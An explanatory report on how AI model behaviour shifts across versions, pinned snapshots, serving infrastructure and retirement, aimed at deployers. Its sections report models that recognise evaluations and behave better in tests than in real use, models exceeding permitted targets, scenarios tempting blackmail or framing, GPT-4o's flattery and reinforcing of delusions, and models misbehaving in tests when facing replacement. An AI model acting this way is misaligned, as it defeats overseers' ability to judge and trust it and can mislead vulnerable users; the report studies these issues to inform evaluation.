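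Scoring each trait separately solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely. If each of seven independent tests has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two traits that had seemed to change and tested them again. Self-interest fell again, but by 12 points instead of 18. Some shrinkage is normal, because chance probably contributed to a change that was picked out for its size. A deployer that sees one alarming result among many should retest that trait on new questions before rejecting the successor.

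### Counting changed outcomes

A company can compute a much simpler measure on its own saved requests. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed AI systems, defines drift as the share of requests for which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. This is written *D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)], where *g* gives the outcome type for request *x*.

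Suppose the support company replays 1,000 old requests. The successor passes to a person 20 requests that the predecessor answered, and answers 20 that the predecessor passed on. The share of requests going to a person has not changed, but *D* is 4%, and the staff know which 40 conversations differ. They still have to read them to tell which changes are improvements and which are failures, because *D* includes both.

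The statistic *D* misses any change that leaves the outcome type the same. If the successor answers a refund question with 60 days where the predecessor correctly gave 30, *D* records no difference, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well. *D* also needs a null test, which compares the predecessor with itself. If the predecessor disagrees with itself on 3% of the requests, a *D* of 4% between the two models is weak evidence that the successor behaves differently.

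### Asking each question several times

Counts of negative flips, such as those by Sheng and Lu, usually rest on one answer per question from each model. A single answer can't show whether the successor always gets a question wrong or only sometimes does. The Reliable Change Index can distinguish these cases. Psychologists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain, and *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts it to language models.

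One study put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to an old and a new model, ten times each. It calculated an index for each question by dividing the change in the share of correct answers by the standard error of that change. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, the standard error was 0.085. A question that went from nine correct answers out of ten to eight has an index of −0.1/0.085, or about −1.2, which is within the noise. One that went from nine to five has an index of about −4.7, which is a reliable decline.

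Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Results reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably got worse on 254, with a typical change of nine answers out of ten on each question. Losses outnumbered gains in law, while economics, physics and psychology improved. A law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher average would have got a model that did worse on law.

Cacioli also checked how well a single answer per question would have detected changes in the Llama update. This method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that had. He estimates that three answers per question would have been enough for good reliability, so the extra sampling needed is modest.

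The study covers two pairs of small models. When Cacioli swapped the version labels at random, chance alone could produce up to 299 losses for Qwen, more than the 254 he observed. But swapping labels reverses a change without making it smaller, so this check shows only that losses were no more common than gains, and the individual losses may well be real.

The choice of questions can also bias the comparison. The successor can't improve on a question that the predecessor always answers correctly, so a test set built from the predecessor's successes can show losses but no gains, even if the successor is better overall. A test set of questions that the predecessor always gets wrong can show only gains.

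### When the model recognises the test

Asking more questions and collecting more answers reduces random error, but it doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". Suppose the predecessor breaks the refund rule in 4% of conversations, both in tests and in real use. The successor also breaks it in 4% of real conversations, but it recognises many of the tests and is more careful in them, so it breaks the rule in only 1% of test conversations. The company would see a large improvement in its test results even though the rate in real use hasn't changed. A null test would not reveal the problem, because the successor is equally careful in both runs.

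Newer models seem better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations, some from tests and some real, and asked which were which. They scored each model on how well it ranked tests above real conversations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families. Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83 over three models. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but that compares a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a large one, Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show whether models think about this unasked or act on it.

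In its own assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. Sonnet 5 also mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, which makes its better results harder to interpret.

A similar dispute followed the release of GPT-6 Astra. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong about what appears to be the same test or a closely related one, objects that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. This weakens the comparison, though it does not prove that Astra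 would have behaved worse otherwise. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The most direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's measured behaviour comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the support company's old model. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the model mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Sonnet 4.5 then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which brought its behaviour closer to that of its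 predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the measured improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have depended on the newer model recognising the tests. But suppressing a feature can also disturb other behaviour, so the cause remains uncertain.

In open models the effect looks smaller. OLMo 3.1 has the same training data as OLMo 3 but had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and its replies mention being tested nearly twice as often. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* takes this comparison from a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. In that study, 3% to 6% of replies mentioned a test, and those replies refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often than others. At the top of both ranges, this would raise the average refusal rate by only about 1 point (6% × 18). If mentions doubled from 3% to 6% with the same 18-point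 gap, a successor's refusal rate would rise by about half a point even if the model were no safer.

Other experiments found that awareness of being tested had little effect, or effects in both directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who directly adjusted models' internal awareness of tests and found that some became safer and others less safe. Kaplan's questions scored 6 out of 7 on average for test-likeness, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others.

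Much of this reassurance concerns stated awareness of being tested, but models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports internal signals that separated tests from ordinary conversation in all six open models studied. At least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of recognising a test.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a particular style more often when a request looked like a test. When they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the style more often on test requests than on ordinary ones, by 7 points. In a smaller repeat of the experiment with a Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65 points. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the result shows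 that silent test recognition can affect answers but doesn't show that it commonly does.

Old tests are the most likely to mislead, because successors may recognise that a scenario is a test when their predecessors took it at face value. Anthropic withheld full results from an older set of scenarios that tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent real behaviour, according to its explanation quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

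A small safety gain on a familiar, artificial test is therefore weak evidence that a successor is safer, while a large gain on realistic requests is much stronger evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of awareness barely agree with one another, and it recommends rewriting test prompts in the style of real use. The support company could ask both models each refund question twice, once in the tidy wording of its test sheet and once as a customer would type it, with an order number and a spelling mistake. If the successor's lead shrinks in the second version, the company should base its decision on that smaller lead.

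## Does pinning a version keep its behaviour fixed?

Pinning a snapshot normally fixes the model's weights, but the provider and the deployer can still change other parts of the service that produces the answers while the model name stays the same. These changes usually matter less than a new model would, though a fault in one of them can make answers much worse.

### From a model name to an answer

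Suppose a customer asks the support company's assistant whether she can still return a pair of shoes. The company's software adds instructions and the relevant page of the refund policy, then sends everything to the provider with a model name and any settings. The provider's system looks up the model name, may screen the request for dangerous content, and passes it to a group of servers.

A server processes the request in a batch with other customers' requests. The weights turn the text into a probability for each possible next token, and the sampling code picks one. This repeats until the answer is complete. If the model uses a tool, such as a search of the order database, the result is added to the text the model processes.

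| Part of the service | Does pinning a snapshot fix it? | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Normally | The provider may store them at a lower numerical precision to save memory |
| Routing and hardware | No | The group of servers, the type of chip and the software on it |
| Batching | No | The number of requests that a server processes together |
| Sampling | No | The code that picks each token, and the settings the provider accepts |
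| Safety filters | No | The requests and answers that the provider blocks or redirects |
| Instructions and tools | No | The company's own prompt, documents and tools, and anything the provider adds |

### What can change behind an alias

With an alias, even the weights can change. The form of a name does not show whether it is an alias, so a deployer has to check the provider's documentation. Anthropic lists claude-opus-4-5 and claude-opus-4-5-20251101 as the same model, and both names retire together, but OpenAI described gpt-5-chat-latest as a name that "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT".

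Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) quote that description in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* and report how much the model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. They studied whether ChatGPT's models encourage delusions in long conversations. Another AI model played a trusting user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, which opened with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or speculative ideas. A judge model scored harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

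In mid-August 2025, gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October, the balance had reversed by a similar factor. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, but GPT-4o behaved about the same in both runs, so a change in the test is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI had most likely pointed the alias at a new snapshot. The size of the reversal is less certain, because human graders found helpful behaviour only about 2.6 times as strong as harmful behaviour in October.

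The same study suggests that behaviour also depends on the parts of the system around the weights. OpenAI presented the API names as a way to test the models in ChatGPT. Yet when the researchers held the conversations in ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about 42% less harmful behaviour than through the API and referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. ChatGPT and the API may have differed in their instructions, filters or fine-tuning, but the researchers could not tell which was responsible.

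### Three faults behind fixed names

In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers from models whose names had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

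The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From August 25, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug was in the sampling. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, because two parts of the calculation used different precision. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a worse fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.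 The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Pinning the dated Sonnet 4 snapshot did not protect against any of the three bugs. The choice of platform mattered more. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs affected neither platform.

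Anthropic had run its usual benchmarks and safety tests, and its engineers normally try changes on a small group of users first. The tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not initially distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints grew more frequent and persistent.

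A deployer's own tests would probably have missed the first bug as well. At its initial rate, about 8 of 1,000 test requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and perhaps only some of those answers would have been noticeably worse. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The repair could also change behaviour slightly, and Anthropic advised that a few users might benefit from readjusting a sampling setting.

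Users can't easily tell an infrastructure fault from chance. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced change in infrastructure, but randomness could also explain a single failed test.

### A dated snapshot with opposite results

One audit suggests that even a dated snapshot's weights can change. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reports opposite results from gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May and June 2026 and calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation.

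Liu had a model answer questions using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step or drawing analogies. GPT-4o judged each answer against a standard one, and the program then made winning strategies more likely and losing ones less likely. Liu measured "coupling", which is how much practice on one kind of task, such as text problems, changed the program's final mix of strategies on another kind, such as visual problems. A coupling of zero means the earlier practice made no difference.

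In May, coupling from text to visual tasks averaged 1.18 over eight runs, and no run scored below 0.73. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, but the runs do not show what caused it. All the June runs used the same program and the same route to the model, so one fault could have affected every run.

One possible cause is that Liu reached GPT-4o through api2d, a proxy service that passes requests on and could have sent them to a different model in either month. Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three such resellers, and 11 failed a check of which model was answering. On one, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini looked more like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The paper masks the resellers' names, so this is not evidence against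 api2d in particular.

A fault in the experiment is also possible, and the exact zeros make it more likely. The program chose strategies partly at random, so even a judge that picked winners by coin toss would leave an uneven mix of strategies, as Liu's random-judge baseline confirms. Two such mixes would almost never be identical. But if the program did not receive GPT-4o's verdicts or could not read them, the mix might never have moved from its starting point, and coupling would then be exactly zero. In a separate test, Liu excluded a GPT-4o result as a "data artifact" after both its accuracy and its preference score were zero. Failed requests could have produced that result too.

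The effect returned on June 27, when Liu used a different service, DMXAPI, and found strong coupling in all ten runs. If OpenAI had updated the snapshot, then either it reversed the update within weeks or the update reached only one of the two services. Liu describes a DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API in one passage, but says in another that no such replication took place.

Several checks could separate these explanations:

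- The June logs should show whether GPT-4o returned readable verdicts and whether the mix of strategies ever moved.
- Sending the same requests to OpenAI's own API and to api2d on the same day would test the route. An update to the snapshot should appear on both, and a substituted model only on api2d.
- Asking GPT-4o to judge the same pairs of answers as in May would test for a change over time, provided someone saved the pairs and the verdicts. Liu did not store the final strategy weights from May.

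An investigator could also try to identify the model from its answers. Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool that sends specially designed questions and compares the replies with those of known models. It was right 96% of the time on servers whose model they knew. A second test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, was right 88% of the time and missed about 19% of substitutions.

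However, a matching fingerprint does not guarantee matching behaviour. The tool identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Either the tool missed a substitution or something else in the service lowered the model's accuracy.

On this evidence, a problem with the proxy or the program is at least as likely as a change to GPT-4o's weights. The case is still a good reason to save raw answers and use the provider's own API for important tests.

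### Different answers at temperature zero

Even when everything works properly, a model can answer identical requests differently. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so its answers should be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

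The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server adds long lists of numbers for every token, and it may group the additions differently when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

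These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more probable in another (46.65% to 46.64%). Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

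One study ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, it was about 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed the variation on AIME'24, but it takes more memory and computation.

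Rounding can also change whether a model refuses a request, though this is rare. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three small open models under different batch conditions. After manual review, the estimated rate of real changes in behaviour was about 0.16%. In a later test of 55 suspected cases, 22 changed on standard software, and none changed when the calculations did not depend on the batch.

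Thinking Machines Lab used the same kind of fix, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate test, the fix slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. Customers of a hosted model can't decide for themselves whether to use it. Repeatable answers are easier to test, but they can still be wrong.

Many of Anthropic's customers can no longer set the temperature to zero. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests to that version that include the setting return an error. Under earlier API versions, models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept only the default value. A company that uses an older model, such as Haiku 4.5, can keep the setting by staying on an earlier API version, so it must pin both the API version and the model. Other customers can steer the model with instructions, and must run it repeatedly to see how much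 its answers vary.

### Comparing three kinds of pin

| | Alias | Hosted snapshot | Open weights on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider can change them | Fixed, if the provider keeps its promise | Fixed, and the deployer can check the files |
| Servers, software and filters | The provider controls them | The provider controls them | The deployer controls them |
| Main cost | Unplanned changes in behaviour | Missed improvements, and a forced switch at retirement | Hardware, skilled staff, security and maintenance |
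| Rounding differences | Remain | Remain | Remain, unless the deployer accepts slower answers |

An alias offers the least stability, but it saves the work of moving to each new version. It may suit a brainstorming tool, where a change in style does little harm. Chen and colleagues found with ChatGPT in 2023 that a service can change substantially within months. An alias is therefore a poor choice for a refund assistant whose staff rely on knowing what mistakes it tends to make.

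A hosted snapshot removes most of that risk with little extra effort, and for many businesses it is the sensible default. But the customer can't inspect the weights, so they have to trust the provider. Running a short, fixed set of questions every week would help catch large changes, especially if the company records the model name, API version and date with each answer.

Open weights give the deployer the most control, but only over models whose developers release them, so the support company could never have run Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The deployer has to freeze the software as well as the weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a different chip, driver or software library can change the calculations, so even a security update may alter some answers. The effect may be small. Kaplan saw a shift of about 3 points after changing servers, but it shrank to 0.3 points when he left out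 replies that took no position.

Pinning a version doesn't stop users' questions or the facts behind the answers from changing. Suppose a shop's assistant gets 2% of delivery questions and 20% of refund questions wrong. If 10% of questions are about refunds and the rest are about delivery, its overall error rate is 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). After the holidays, refunds make up 40% of questions, and the error rate rises to 9.2%, although the assistant is no worse at either kind of question. If the shop then extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days and nobody updates the instructions, the assistant will keep telling customers they have 30 days.

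## How long can a known model be kept, and who decides?

Pinning a version works only until the provider retires it. The support company could call its Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot until November 30, 2026, after which requests would fail. Anthropic chose the date, and the company could decide only how to use the notice period.

### What providers promise

Providers and the cloud hosts that sell access to their models each set their own notice periods, so one model can have several retirement dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives the terms for models launched on Amazon Bedrock since September 7, 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers older ones. Microsoft sets a retirement date when a model launches on its Foundry service. Google's *Gemini deprecations* has listed the earliest possible shutdown date for each model, but no minimum notice period.

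| Provider | Promised notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Notice can be shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Each current model has a tentative earliest retirement date, about a year after release |
| Google (Gemini API) | No general minimum | Google often sends requests to a newer model instead of rejecting them |
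| AWS (newer models on Bedrock) | 6 months for most models, 45 days for some | New customers cannot adopt a model once its notice period begins |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | No extensions |

Users may get little time with a successor even when the current model's retirement date is far off. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a better candidate might appear. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a post on Google's forum, a developer using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash asked what to move to before a June 2026 deadline, since the newer models were still previews. Google eventually served both 2.5 models until December.

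### How long models last

Anthropic has narrowly kept its promise. Sonnet 4.5 customers got 61 days' notice, and all six of Anthropic's retirement notices from December 2025 to November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. Customers of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had received about six months.

OpenAI gave its full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. But on October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, only three months later, so a deployer that had planned on six months lost half its time. OpenAI's policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance, but the company has not given either as a reason, or any other. It may have treated these models as specialised variants, although they do not resemble its examples of such variants, which are models for chat, coding and deep research.

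Google has replaced some of its newest models within weeks. It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on August 13, 2026. On October 8, it announced the model's deprecation and said that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, users of Gemini 4 Argon got 14 days' notice and users of Gemini 2.5 Pro got 29. Google had said in September that it would serve the 2.5 models "until further notice", and it gave notice 45 days later.

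The lifetimes below apply to each provider's own service. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they start on the date in the snapshot's name, which can be a few weeks before the public release.

| Model | Start | End | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 891 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 774 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 640 days |
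| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 532 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 491 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 63 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 56 days |

A short deployment limits how well anyone can get to know a model. At 10,000 conversations a day, a deployer would collect 560,000 in 56 days. Even if none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 187,000 by the rule of three.

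### Errors, rerouting and other hosts

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it return an error, so a product that depends on it stops working and the product's owner finds out at once. When Google reroutes requests, the old name works like an alias for the new model, and the product may keep running on a model that its owner hasn't tested. The replacement can also be a different kind of model, as when Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash. That change also required some customers to rewrite their code.

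Other hosts are more cautious. Microsoft upgrades many deployments automatically, but customers can refuse the upgrade and let the deployment stop. Databricks, a data platform that hosts models, may temporarily redirect requests if a partner retires a model on short notice, but its *AI models maintenance policy* allows this only if the replacement is compatible and has the same price.

Some deployers can keep a model longer by using another host. AWS plans to serve Claude Sonnet 4.5 until April 8, 2027, more than four months after Anthropic stopped serving it. But AWS closed the model to new customers on October 8, 2026, so the support company had eight days after Anthropic's notice to start using it there. AWS also warns that prices may rise from January.

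A host's general promise may not hold in every region. AWS promises six months' notice for its older models, but it lists only 34 days for Claude 3 Haiku in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore. It had started the notice period in other regions seven months earlier. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer pointed out a similar discrepancy between two of the company's services, one of which listed an October 2026 retirement date while the other listed none.

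Fine-tuned versions are usually retired along with the model they came from. A company that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on its own examples through OpenAI will lose that version on January 14, 2027. It also can't train a replacement on OpenAI's self-serve platform after January 6, when the platform stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft gives customers more time. It listed October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1 itself, but October 2027 for fine-tuned versions already in use.

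### Why labs retire models

Cost is the main limit on how long a known model can be kept available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

A server can answer quickly only if the model's weights are already loaded into its chips' memory. It can process many requests for one model together, but requests for another model need different weights and usually different chips. Suppose each copy of an old model needs eight chips, and the provider runs two copies of each model in case one fails. Twenty old models would then occupy 320 chips (20 × 8 × 2), even with no requests. If few people used those models, most of the chips would sit idle while customers of the newest model waited.

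Old models also take up engineers' time. Any change to the server software can break a model that used to work, so engineers have to test each change on every model still in service. Tests can easily miss such a fault, as with Anthropic's sampling bug of August 2025, which affected only certain models and batch sizes.

OpenAI and Google have given similar reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI said it would remove o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT so that it could serve its newer models better. Users got 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. When Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September, it said this would help maintain enough capacity.

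These costs justify charging more for an old model, but they do not rule out keeping it. A hospital that needs four months to test a model with a one-year life might gladly pay for another year. Microsoft plans to keep GPT-4.1 in its US government cloud until October 2027, a year longer than on its commercial schedule, so longer support is feasible for at least some customers.

Deployers can sometimes pay to keep a model longer. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between customers and model providers. AWS also offers a period of extended access to some older models, at a price set by the provider. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that price was $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens from December 2025, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*.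 Dedicated servers would probably be affordable for a bank but too expensive for a small shop.

Models with open weights offer more secure access, because no provider can take back the files. Hosts still retire these models. Databricks retired one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on November 5, 2026, about three months after the date in its name, but a customer could still run the same weights elsewhere. Labs could in principle release the weights of their closed models at retirement, but this would give competitors valuable information, and a lab could never withdraw a released model that later proved dangerous.

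### GPT-4o's removal and return

The best-known dispute over retiring a model involved people who used ChatGPT directly. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users.

Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It also promised substantial notice before any future removal, as VentureBeat reported.

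Even then, users who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model during conversations about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI, 2026). Business, enterprise and education customers could keep it in custom assistants until April 3. OpenAI said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

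That share is small, but it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If the figure includes free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share was higher among users who could.

Developers could not fully preserve the model either. They could use ChatGPT's later version of GPT-4o through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, until OpenAI removed the alias on February 17, 2026. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, but according to Wu, it had not done so by August 2026. The newest snapshot dates from November 2024, so developers could not pin the version that users were defending.

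### A loss to users or a safer replacement?

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building routines around its answers, much as the support company's staff had done with Sonnet 4.5. These users could have to start again when they switched models, even if the new one was more capable.

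Wu used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides expressing attachment, users questioned whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Posts under a protest hashtag come from people who already object, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts. The two studies are therefore good evidence of what some users lost, but not of how many lost it.

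The way OpenAI made the switch probably added to the anger. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) links the backlash to the short notice and the lack of an option to stay with GPT-4o. Lai found that complaints about lost choice helped turn individual grievances into a protest about users' rights. A longer overlap between the models could have eased the anger without obliging OpenAI to keep GPT-4o indefinitely.

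Some critics of GPT-4o thought its appeal was the problem. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would "die soon". He later apologised for the phrasing. According to VentureBeat, he argued that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. He saw the campaign to save the model as evidence that it had learned to please people too well.

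*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, likewise suggests treating the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That fits many of the posts, but probably not those about disrupted work. Popularity alone is also poor evidence against a model, since people defend products that serve them well.

The stronger case against GPT-4o rests on how it behaved, but it also depends on the successor behaving better, which was doubtful at first. In the delusion tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the chat version of GPT-5 did badly in August 2025 and did not do much better until October.

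Sycophancy was a good reason to move vulnerable users to a safer model, but it does not fully explain why OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it did. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI cited low use and better replacements. It also left older GPT-4o snapshots available to developers for another 11 months, although businesses may use them in settings where emotional reliance is less likely.

### Keeping the weights

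A provider can stop serving a model without destroying it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap because the files do not occupy the chips needed to run models.

Under this promise, Anthropic could load Sonnet 4.5 again to investigate an old failure or compare it with a successor, but deployers such as the support company still could not send it questions. Anthropic hopes one day to make past models publicly available again.

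Anthropic's reasons include four downsides of retiring a model. Retirement hurts users and researchers, and some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The company's most speculative concern is that a model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic promised to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a guide for those users.

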